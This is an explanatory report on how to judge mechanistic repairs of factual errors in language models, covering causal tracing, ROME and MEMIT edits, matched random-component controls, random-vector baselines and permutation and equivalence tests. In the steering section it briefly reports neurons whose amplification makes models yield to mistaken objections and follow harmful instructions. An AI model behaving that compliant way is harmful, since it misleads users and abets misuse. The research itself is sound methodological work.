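# Random-component and untargeted baselines for judging mechanistic repairs of factual errors

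## What a mechanistic repair is and what a baseline can show

A mechanistic repair is a change that researchers make to the part of a language model they think caused a mistake, in order to correct the model's answer. Such repairs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Besides making answers more accurate, researchers use a successful repair as evidence that the part they changed was probably at fault. The strength of that evidence depends on how the repair compares with baselines, chiefly the same change made to randomly chosen parts and simpler ways of improving answers that don't require a theory of where the mistake arose.

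*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanistic repair of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model completed the sentence "The country that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to is" with "France". Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. Li and colleagues kept only questions whose two halves the model answers correctly on their own, so missing knowledge did not cause the error. They traced the mistake to the attention parts of the 18th and 19th of the model's 32 layers and edited a matrix of weights there. The edited model answered "United States of America" to rewordings of the question. It also changed its answer from Paris to Baltimore when asked in which city Dupin's creator died, a question not used to make the edit.

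The Baltimore answer makes it hard to dismiss the repair as rote. It is much weaker evidence that layers 18 and 19 caused the error, because the same edit at layer 12 might also have produced Baltimore. Li and colleagues did edit other layers, and the results agreed with their diagnosis, but the corrected answer alone could not have shown this.

### The parts and how they recall a fact

LLaMA and nearly all other current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream. A stack of layers then updates that vector, and each layer does so purely by addition:

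new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of separate attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each token alone. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the input activates that neuron. This report uses "component" to mean any layer, head, MLP or neuron that a researcher can change separately.

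The usual account of factual recall comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023). For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs in the early layers add a wide range of information related to the company to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the enriched vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions.

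They studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account covers only successful recall. Applying it to wrong answers requires assuming that recall fails in the same components that carry it out when it succeeds.

### Ways of diagnosing and of intervening

A diagnosis is the claim that particular components are responsible for an error, or for the recall of a fact. The best-known diagnostic procedure is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store its internal states. They then run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which sharply lowers the probability of "Seattle". In a third run they keep the noise but restore one stored state, and measure how far that probability recovers. Hase, Bansal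 and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the probability of the correct answer was 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one. On their fractional scale, restoring it to 0.462 would score one half. Li and colleagues used a similar method for Dupin. They replaced single module outputs with those from a run on the simpler question, which names Poe, and looked for the replacements that most favored the right answer.

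Probing takes less computation. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a component's activations to predict something such as whether an answer is true, and the components with the most accurate probes become the diagnosis. Sparse neuron selection applies the same idea to all neurons at once. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a classifier that separates false answers from correct ones by how much each neuron contributes, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. Both methods select components by correlation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can often decode information from a component even when the model does not use that information to produce its answer.

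The interventions differ mostly in how much freedom they give the researcher:

- Rescaling multiplies a component's activation by a number. Gao and colleagues used factors from 0, which silences a neuron, to 3.
- Steering in its common form adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, for instance the average activation on truthful answers minus the average on untruthful ones.
- A weight edit changes a matrix permanently. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, makes a minimal ("rank-one") change to one MLP matrix, so that the internal pattern for a subject retrieves a new attribute. The Dupin repair uses the same algebra on an attention matrix.
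- Confined training runs ordinary gradient descent but lets only the chosen components change.

Rescaling sets one number, while training confined to part of the model may fit millions to the desired output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on these methods, warns that training the wrong subset can shift a behaviour to other components. The model would then produce the desired behaviour through components that had nothing to do with the original fault.

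### How much a success supports the diagnosis

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the template that much of this work follows. Researchers find a candidate location by some heuristic, edit the model's representations there, see the behaviour change as expected, and count the change in favour of the location. The weak point is the last step. A success supports a diagnosis only so far as success is likelier if the diagnosis is true than if it is false. The quantity to know is a likelihood ratio:

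P(success if the diagnosis is true) / P(success if the diagnosis is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair succeeds 90% of the time when it acts on the component that is really at fault. If it would also succeed 80% of the time under a false diagnosis, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a success should raise confidence in the diagnosis from, say, 20% to about 22%. If it would succeed only 10% of the time under a false diagnosis, the ratio is 9, and the same experimental result, with the same corrected answers, should raise confidence from 20% to about 69%.

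An intervention that works almost anywhere is informative mainly when it fails. In the 80% case, a failed repair halves the odds (0.1/0.2), a much larger change than a success produces.

A long list of corrected answers does not solve the problem either. If each success multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 1.125, twenty in a row multiply them more than tenfold. But that calculation requires knowing the success rates under both a true and a false diagnosis, and it assumes that the questions are independent. The rate under a false diagnosis is usually unknown, and an edit strong enough to correct one answer from the wrong place will probably correct the next nineteen too.

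Philosophers call this principle the Law of Likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, Bayesians can derive it from Bayes' theorem, while likelihoodists adopt it as an axiom and apply it only where the likelihoods have well-defined objective values. By the likelihoodists' standard, a repair on its own supports no hypothesis, because no theory of transformers predicts how often an edit in the wrong place should work, so researchers have to measure that rate.

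One reason to expect a high rate is that the intervention itself may supply the answer. All components add their outputs to the same residual stream, so if one head can add a particular vector, another often can too. The Dupin edit makes the chosen matrix respond to the hard question with an output that Li and colleagues recorded while the model was processing a question that named Poe. That output may already contain much of the answer. This is even clearer with confined training, where the optimiser adjusts the weights until the model gives the desired answer. When Wang and Veitch optimised their edits for truthful answers, edits at randomly drawn attention heads were often as good as edits at the heads their probes had picked.

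A random-component control estimates how often an intervention improves answers when no diagnosis guides the choice of components. The researcher applies the same intervention as in the targeted repair to randomly drawn components, matched to the diagnosed ones in number, kind and size, and records how often the answers improve. The net effect is the targeted repair's effect minus the controls' average effect.

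This is still an estimate, because a mistaken diagnosis does not select components at random. Localization procedures tend to pick heavily used components, and changing one of those has large effects whatever its function. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing mechanistic claims about models' explanations of themselves, reports that a set of 24 top-ranked components recovered an effect at 2.42 times the random level. The paper does not treat this as a localization, because any component that matters for producing fluent text would register on the measure used, and a control that ignores such general importance can indicate a location where none exists.

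### Three claims, three comparisons

People who report a repair may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one is easily taken for evidence for another.

- The intervention does something. The comparison is with the same model left alone.
- The location matters. The comparison is with random components.
- The repair is useful. The comparison is with untargeted baselines, such as a better prompt or light fine-tuning, meaning a brief round of training with no diagnosis behind it. Light fine-tuning often takes the form of LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices in place of the matrices themselves.

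A repair that outperforms the untouched model shows that a change at that location can alter the answer. Wang and Veitch call this evidence for localization only in a tautological sense. The strictest sense of localization would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. According to Hase and colleagues, a successful edit leaves open whether success rises with the strength of the localization, whether editing that component is necessary or the best option, and whether the same change could come from elsewhere in the network.

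If a repair clearly outperforms the same intervention on random components, the choice of components mattered, but other components might have worked as well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the neurons of Gao and colleagues and found that silencing them had a small but statistically significant effect, which random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce. Yet 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons outside the selection, so many of those might have had the same effect. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) study circuits, small subnetworks thought to carry out a task. They test separately whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in it, and whether it contains anything superfluous. Circuits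 that they had hard-coded into a model met these criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

A repair's usefulness is largely independent of whether the diagnosis behind it is correct. ROME reliably changes stored facts, even though Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit.

Conversely, an experiment can be sound evidence about where a computation goes wrong even if a prompt corrects the errors far more effectively. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions like the Dupin one. They suspected that models often work out the first step too late, in layers that can no longer look up the second. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the rest of the computation again. Depending on the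 model and the position, between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers became correct for at least one choice of layers. They also wrote that this was not a practical method, and that prompting the model to reason step by step would be far more effective for anyone who only wants correct answers.

Beating fine-tuning proves little about location either. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies failures of AI agents rather than factual errors, trained two LoRA updates on identical corrections, one across the whole model and one confined to the eight layers picked out by its causal analysis. On a Qwen model, the confined update had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for the other. It scored slightly worse on the errors being corrected but did less damage to behaviour that had been fine before. This is a practical reason to confine the update, but only a comparison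 with another band of eight layers could show whether the chosen layers were special.

A repair can change nothing even if the diagnosis behind it is correct. The intervention may have been too weak, or other components may have compensated. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later parts of a model partly compensate after researchers remove an attention head. They also describe the opposite error, in zebra finches. Silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but the song comes back after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, which made the silenced region seem more important to the song than it is.

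### Repairing, injecting, removing and steering

Only some of the experiments in this literature are repairs in the strict sense of restoring a working process. In the Dupin case, recall fails because the model does not combine two facts it has learned, so a diagnosis can be right or wrong about where the process broke. If a model never learned the fact, any fix has to supply the answer from outside.

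Much of the best-controlled evidence comes from inserting factual errors rather than repairing them. CounterFact, the dataset on which Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME, pairs each true statement with a false target, and a successful edit makes the model assert the falsehood, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. Such an edit may override the true fact without removing it, so it can succeed without targeting the place where the model stores that fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, successfully inserting a fact at one middle layer does not distinguish that layer from the other middle layers.

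An edit that removes a fact only has to stop the model from giving an answer, and general damage to the model will also do that. Hase and colleagues tested erasure separately. They also tested a variant they call fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer even though noise has corrupted the subject. Fact forcing is the closest of their tasks to a repair. It was also the task where causal tracing best predicted edit success, though the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

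Steering towards truthful answers shifts a general tendency. Wang and Veitch used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model may do better on them by becoming more sceptical of popular beliefs, without recalling any particular fact better. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying the neurons they studied made models more inclined to accept false premises, yield to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general readiness to comply, which is very different from an error about a single fact, such as one about Edgar Allan Poe.

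## How to choose random components and test the difference

If the random sets contain fewer neurons than the diagnosed set, or if the researcher disturbs them less, the targeted repair will tend to do better than the random ones whether or not the diagnosis is right. In a careful comparison, the researcher first matches the random sets to the diagnosed one, then fits and tunes the intervention separately for each set. The researcher runs all the interventions on the same questions, including some that the model already answers correctly, and tests the targeted repair directly against the random ones.

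### Matching the random sets to the diagnosed one

The first thing to match is the kind of component. If a diagnosis names four MLPs and the controls mix MLPs with attention heads, the diagnosed set may outperform the controls only because MLPs are better places to intervene. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained selected components to replace true facts with false ones, so they were injecting errors rather than repairing them. They used two random baselines, one drawn from all components and one drawn only from MLPs. The second let them check whether training any MLPs would have worked as well as training the ones they had diagnosed.

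The number of components matters because large random sets can work surprisingly well. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, compared how well hallucination could be detected from the top-ranked neurons and from an equal number of random ones. The top-ranked neurons were better mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons the two kinds of set performed about equally well. The same thing can happen when neurons are used for repair rather than detection. A comparison of 300 diagnosed neurons with 50 random ones could show a gap that would vanish at equal numbers.

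What an edit can still affect depends on its layer. On the usual account of factual recall, the heads that extract an attribute are in the upper layers, so heads drawn at random from the whole network would mostly be in layers where no extraction happens. For a claim about particular heads or neurons, the random set should therefore contain as many components from each layer as the diagnosed set does. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, where they edited Gemma 4 models that got stuck repeating themselves in long factual lists. They were repairing repetition and did not expect their edits to supply missing facts. In one model they switched off three "experts" (alternative MLPs that the model chooses between for each token), two in layer 21 and one in layer 22. Each random control switched off two other experts in layer 21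 and one in layer 22. If the diagnosed component is a whole layer, matching on layer leaves nothing to compare it with, so the controls have to be other layers.

When the intervention is training, the sets also need equal numbers of parameters. MLP matrices are usually several times larger than attention matrices, so two sets with the same number of matrices can differ greatly in how many weights are trainable. More trainable weights make it easier to fit the desired answers, wherever those weights are in the model. Guo and colleagues set the cut-off for each localization so that every localization and the random baseline had the same number of parameters.

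The size of the disturbance is probably the easiest difference to overlook when choosing random components. Localization procedures tend to pick active neurons, and silencing a barely active neuron does almost nothing, so a diagnosed set can beat a random one simply because silencing it removes more from the residual stream. One remedy is to match the sets on activity. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) silenced 26 features linked to a model's tendency to correct itself after steering had pushed it off topic. It compared them with three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Silencing the diagnosed features lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Silencing the random features raised it to 4.2%, a change that was not statistically significant.

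For weight edits, the researcher can match sizes directly. In *DV-Lens* (2026), each control replaced the selected columns of a weight matrix with others ranked within 5% of them by size, and rescaled the random update to match the size of the real one. The real edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average and the controls in 3.1%. Each condition had only one random draw, so the comparison doesn't show how much the control results vary between draws.

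Two interventions with identical settings can disturb a model by different amounts. For example, erasing the part of an activation h that lies along a unit vector v is an edit of size |h · v|, which can be large for one direction and close to zero for another. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore recommends measuring the size of the edits after making them. The recommendation comes from its own tests, in which one of four models passed the main criterion on one measure, but the diagnosed and control edits turned out to differ in size, which left the cause of the result uncertain. For a repair, the natural measurement is how far each set's intervention moves the residual stream, averaged over the questions.

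The operation also has to be the same. "Switching off" a component can mean replacing its output with zeros, its average output or its output on another prompt, and the choice can change which components look important. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits on a task about the order of years. The standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well above the better one in 4.4% of pairs when they filled in activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they filled in zeros.

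### Fitting and tuning the intervention for each set

Each attention head has its own coordinates, so a steering vector computed for one head is meaningless in another. When Wang and Veitch tested steering towards truthful answers, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed new vectors for every set and tried a range of strengths on each.

Even this comparison may be biased against the random heads. Wang and Veitch based both the diagnosis and the steering vectors on how a head's activations differ between true and false answers. If the activations hardly differ, the vector is mostly noise, so a random head may do badly even if a better vector would have worked there. Wang and Veitch suspected this of their own result and therefore optimised the intervention separately at each location.

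Tuning can favour the diagnosed set in a similar way. Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths on the diagnosed heads, keeps the best, and applies it to the random heads. That strength suits the diagnosed heads, and their score is also inflated, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually higher than the true effect. Testing on fresh questions removes the inflation, but the strength is still one chosen for the diagnosed heads. The experiment by Lazaridis and colleagues has this limitation. They found their edits by trying many neurons and operations and examining complete answers. In the smallest model, they ended up multiplying one neuron's output weights by −0.8 and another's by 3. For the random controls, they applied the selected edit's operation to other neurons without a separate search. They tested on held-out prompts and seeds, which improves the design, but a win there shows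 that a searched edit beats an unsearched one, not how much the ranking that suggested the neurons contributed.

A fair comparison repeats the whole search for every random set. With ten strengths and 19 random sets, that means 190 extra runs, which take little compute for steering but can take a lot for training. A researcher without enough compute could tune the diagnosed set less, or use one strength, fixed in advance, for all sets.

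All of these choices should be final before anyone looks at the test questions. *What Would Falsify It?* divides the items into three groups: one for building the method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final test. It also forbids choosing the location by how well the intervention works there, since that turns the experiment into a search, and the problem grows with the number of locations tried.

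### Which components to draw from

The simplest design draws components uniformly at random from the whole model. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses this design for models that process both images and text. Silencing the heads diagnosed as driving hallucination reduced it, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it near its original level, averaged over five draws. This makes it unlikely that silencing just any heads would help. It does not show that the diagnosed heads differ from other heads in the same layers, because the controls mostly came from elsewhere. Drawing controls from the same layers tests for such a difference, so it is the better default for most claims about heads or neurons.

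The components that the localization ranked lowest are too weak a control to use in place of random ones. If the ranking measured how much each component affects the answer, the lowest-ranked components affect it least by construction, and nearly any other set would outperform them. At most, such a comparison shows that the ranking isn't reversed.

The strictest design draws comparison components whose activity closely tracks that of the diagnosed ones. Cavus and colleagues propose it for future work as part of a five-step protocol for testing claims about neurons. If another neuron's activity nearly matches a diagnosed neuron's, a selection method that looks for a few good predictors may keep either one more or less by chance. Comparing the diagnosed neurons with their close matches can show whether they are special as individuals. If they aren't, the diagnosis may still be right about the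 signal that the whole group carries. A tie with these matches would weaken the diagnosis much less than a loss to random neurons from the same layer.

Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the diagnosed components in the pool they draw from. Lazaridis and colleagues removed them, while *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which averages over ten random sets, kept them. The choice hardly matters for small sets, because if 16 of 1,024 heads are diagnosed, a random draw of 16 contains on average 0.25 diagnosed heads. It can change the result for large sets. Shi and colleagues found that removing each of four circuits that earlier researchers had discovered in trained transformers did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, and so could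 include parts of the discovered circuit, this was no longer true of one of the four. Leaving the diagnosed components in is better because it makes the test harder to pass, and because the permutation test described below assumes that the diagnosed set could itself have been drawn.

None of these designs fully imitates a mistaken diagnosis, which tends to select heavily used components. Some random components are heavily used too. In one check in *What Would Falsify It?*, a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. Researchers can also match the sets on general importance, for instance on how much silencing each component harms performance on ordinary text. Alternatively, they can shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" on the training answers, rerun the entire localization, and apply the repair to the components it selects. This selection keeps the procedure's general biases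 but does not depend on the real difference between right and wrong answers.

Scrambled labels have a long history in probing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model's activations say little about it. They gave probes a control task with random labels, for instance an arbitrary part of speech for each distinct word, and defined

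selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A diagnosis based on probes with low selectivity is suspect before any repair begins. But selectivity relies on the assumption that the model cannot help with the random task, which may be false. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses the language model itself as the probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. It would have ranked last in the study by selectivity, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite.

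### Random directions at the diagnosed location

Another control keeps the diagnosed components but replaces the vector added there with a random one. It tests whether the content of the edit matters at that location. People call both this and the random-component control a "random baseline", but a repair that beats random vectors might work just as well at many other components.

Researchers usually draw a vector at random and scale it to the length of the vector being tested. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted vectors into a model's activations at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position. With 600 random vectors and 180,000 trials per model, the three models answered correctly in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, far less often than with vectors that represented real concepts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports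 a similar control for a vector that makes a model decline to answer. Random vectors had no clear systematic effect, but this result comes from a single run.

Purely random vectors are a weak baseline because they lack the structure of real activations, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes better baselines, such as the difference between two artificial activations that have the same pattern of variation as real ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) used differences between real activations on randomly paired texts as a baseline. Its concept vectors were differences between activations on texts paired by concept, so the two kinds of vector differed only in meaning.

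The hardest baseline to beat is a vector fitted to scrambled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* describes an experiment on whether a model's explanation of its answer uses a misleading hint that influenced the answer. In the model with the largest effect, the fitted direction clearly beat random directions with realistic variation in all three runs. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result would have looked convincing if random directions had been the only control.

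Random vectors sometimes produce correct answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied internal states from a run in which a model reasoned step by step through an arithmetic problem into a run in which it had to answer at once. When they replaced copies that had led to the right answer with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the replacements still produced it. The two models they tested could perhaps have solved some of these problems anyway, since they answered 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems correctly without any copying.

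### Questions the model first got wrong

Repair experiments usually begin with questions that the model answered wrongly. Since these answers can only stay wrong or become right, any disturbance that shuffles them will produce some repairs.

Chance also produces apparent repairs when the model samples its answers. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and happens to get it wrong in the first run, a second run has a 30% chance of being correct with no intervention. Lazaridis and colleagues saw something similar when they reran two looping outputs in different software and neither looped again. One control is to rerun the unedited model on the same questions with new random seeds and count the "repairs". A stricter definition of failure also helps. Cavus and colleagues counted a question as hallucinated only if all ten sampled answers were wrong. Even then, a question that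 the model gets right 10% of the time would pass as a consistent failure about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The chance rate is even higher for multiple-choice questions, so a correction rate can look good without beating it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models which of their answers were wrong and asked for new ones. Switching to another option at random would have been right a third of the time. Two models beat that rate, correcting 41.3% and 37.2% of their errors, one matched it, and the other two corrected only about 17%.

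The experiment also needs questions that the model first answered correctly, so that the researcher can subtract the answers the intervention spoils from those it corrects. Overall accuracy does not show how many answers fall into each group. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. As *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out, GPT-4 may have corrected between none and all nine of its errors, while spoiling between 8 and 17 correct answers. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, and the score rose to 195. That version could not spoil a correct answer, and neither can a repair experiment that tests only failures.

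*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) shows how to report both the errors a repair fixes and the errors it introduces. Researchers had a model go back to the step where its reasoning went wrong and continue from there. On a word-sorting task, this corrected 23.5% of the wrong answers and made 11.1% of the right answers wrong. They also had the model go back to a randomly chosen step, which is the equivalent of a random-component control for written reasoning.

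### Testing the difference, with an invented example

Suppose a model answers 400 questions wrongly and a targeted repair corrects 72 of them. Nineteen matched random sets of components, each with its own fitted and tuned intervention, correct 52 on average, and the best corrects 69. The net effect is 72 − 52 = 20 questions, or 5 percentage points. The random sets reproduce 52/72, or 72%, of the raw effect.

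The relevant test compares the targeted repair directly with the random sets. Testing each against the untouched model and comparing the verdicts would be a mistake. Here both would easily pass. In a smaller experiment, the targeted repair might just reach significance and the random sets just miss it, even though the difference between them was well within what chance would produce. The significance test in the study by Cavus and colleagues has this weakness, since it compares silencing the diagnosed neurons with no intervention.

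A permutation test does this by ranking. If the diagnosed set were no better than a draw from the same pool, it would be equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 sets (itself and the n random ones). The p-value is the chance of placing at least as high as it did:

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

where r is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the diagnosed one. In the example r is 0 and n is 19, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one random set had corrected 72 questions or more, p would be 0.10.

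Many people would use r/n instead, which gives zero here and produces too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that r/n ignores the error in estimating, from a few random draws, how often chance would do as well. By their formula, someone who draws 20 random sets and accepts any r/n of 0.05 or less will get a false alarm 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time when there is no real effect.

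The number of random sets therefore limits how small p can be. With five draws the minimum is 1/6, or 0.167, however large the effect. With ten it is 0.091, and with 16 it is 0.059. Lazaridis and colleagues drew five per model, too few for this test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Their controls were still informative, because in two of their settings the selected edit could not be distinguished from chance. Wang and Veitch report p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for their first comparison with 16 random sets. A permutation test over those sets cannot give a value that small, so it must depend on further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the distribution.

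Such assumptions can be risky because the effects of random sets need not follow a bell curve. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), researchers silenced random sets of neurons, and a few sets included neurons that the whole model depended on. These sets gave the distribution of effects a long tail, and its spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. They therefore reported effects as differences from the random average, without dividing by the spread. They also tested 16 concepts separately, which calls for a stricter threshold. Under the usual correction, the smallest of the 16 p-values has to be at most 0.05/16, or 1/320. Their 320 random sets allowed a minimum p-value of 1/321, just below this threshold.

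A p-value of 0.05 from 19 draws also does not establish that the diagnosed set is better than 90% of random sets, because a set exactly at the 90% mark would beat all 19 about 13.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues test this stronger claim with 100 random circuits and a binomial test, which requires a circuit to beat at least 96 of the 100. If the circuit beat every random one, 29 draws would be enough.

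The permutation test accounts for chance in which components are drawn but treats the 400 questions as fixed. To test whether the result would hold for other questions, the researcher compares the two interventions question by question. Suppose a typical random set corrects 52 questions, 30 of which are among the 72 that the targeted repair corrects. The targeted repair then corrects 42 questions that the random set misses, and the random set corrects 22 that the targeted repair misses. McNemar's test uses only these 64 questions and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 22, which is about 2%. If the two interventions had shared 50 corrections, the split would have been 22 to 2 and the probability less than 1 in 20,000. The totals are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only totals omits the overlap needed for this test.

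Researchers can cover all 19 random sets with a paired bootstrap, in which they draw questions at random with replacement, recompute the net effect each time, and report the range of results. All results for a question have to stay together in each draw, as in the analysis by Geng and colleagues.

Unlike the net effect, the 72% figure changes when corrections that occur by chance are subtracted. Suppose that the unedited model, run again, corrects 40 of the 400 questions by chance. The targeted repair then adds 32 corrections and the average random set adds 12, so random sets reproduce only 38% of what the repair adds, while the net effect is still 20. This can change a verdict that depends on the ratio. *What Would Falsify It?* requires the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below that limit. A ratio of 72% would fail, while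 38% might pass, depending on the width of the interval.

Counting the correct answers that each intervention spoils can change the comparison further. Suppose the model also answered 600 other questions correctly, and the targeted repair spoils 30 of these answers while a typical random set spoils 14. Over all 1,000 questions, before allowing for chance, the targeted repair has a net gain of 42 correct answers and the random set 38, so the targeted repair's advantage shrinks from 20 questions to 4.

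Failing to find a difference doesn't establish that random components did about as well, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. That claim needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance what margin of difference is too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Suppose the margin is 10 questions in 1,000, and the two sets' results also differ on 32 of the 600 initially correct answers. The interval then runs from about −12 to 20, so the data support neither a difference nor equivalence. With this much disagreement, even if the two sets were truly equal, the researcher would need about 8,200 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within one percentage point, or roughly 2,000 for a margin of two points.

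A test of whether random components work about as well as diagnosed ones should start by assuming that the two differ by more than a set tolerance, then look for evidence against this. Shi and colleagues do the reverse when they check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. They assume that it does, within a tolerance, and look for evidence that it doesn't. A circuit can therefore pass because the test had too little data to detect the difference, and they note that they did not study how often this happens.

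## Comparing the diagnosed layer with other layers

In the best-known comparison of a diagnosed layer with other layers, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to diagnose where a model stored each of several hundred facts, then edited each fact at nine layers. The success of an edit depended heavily on the layer, but the diagnosis did not help predict which layer would work. Their main experiment replaced true answers with false ones, so it tested the diagnosis for injecting errors rather than repairing them.

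### How causal tracing scores a layer

A component's score in causal tracing is the recovery that its clean state brings about in the run with the corrupted subject. Meng and colleagues report this recovery as a rise in probability. Hase and colleagues divide it by the amount of probability that the corruption removed:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Each P is the probability of the true answer. An effect of 0 means restoring the states left this probability unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it brought back the original probability.

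A single MLP usually contributes too little to recover the answer, so researchers restore the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs together. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time and scored each layer at the token where this worked best. Restoring layers in groups makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible. With groups of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5 and the score for layer 5 from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage unrelated to what it stores.

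Meng and colleagues found that corrupting the subject in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, so ROME edits an MLP there. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

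### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a layer

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject, say the Space Needle, produces at its last token. The value v is the output that the MLP should give in response. ROME finds v by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. It then replaces W with

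W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes the keys that the matrix usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, because the fraction cancels and leaves Wk + v − Wk. The factor C⁻¹ limits the disturbance to other keys.

This procedure does not depend on where the model stored the old fact. The researcher can search for v at any layer, and the search succeeds if the later layers can turn some vector added there into "Paris".

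MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, again because of causal tracing. It first finds the internal state at layer 8 that would produce each new answer. Then it edits the layers in order, and each one closes an equal share of the gap that remains: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth of the rest at layer 4, and whatever is left at layer 8. The change to each matrix is

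Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between the desired and current outputs, and C again stands for the keys already in use.

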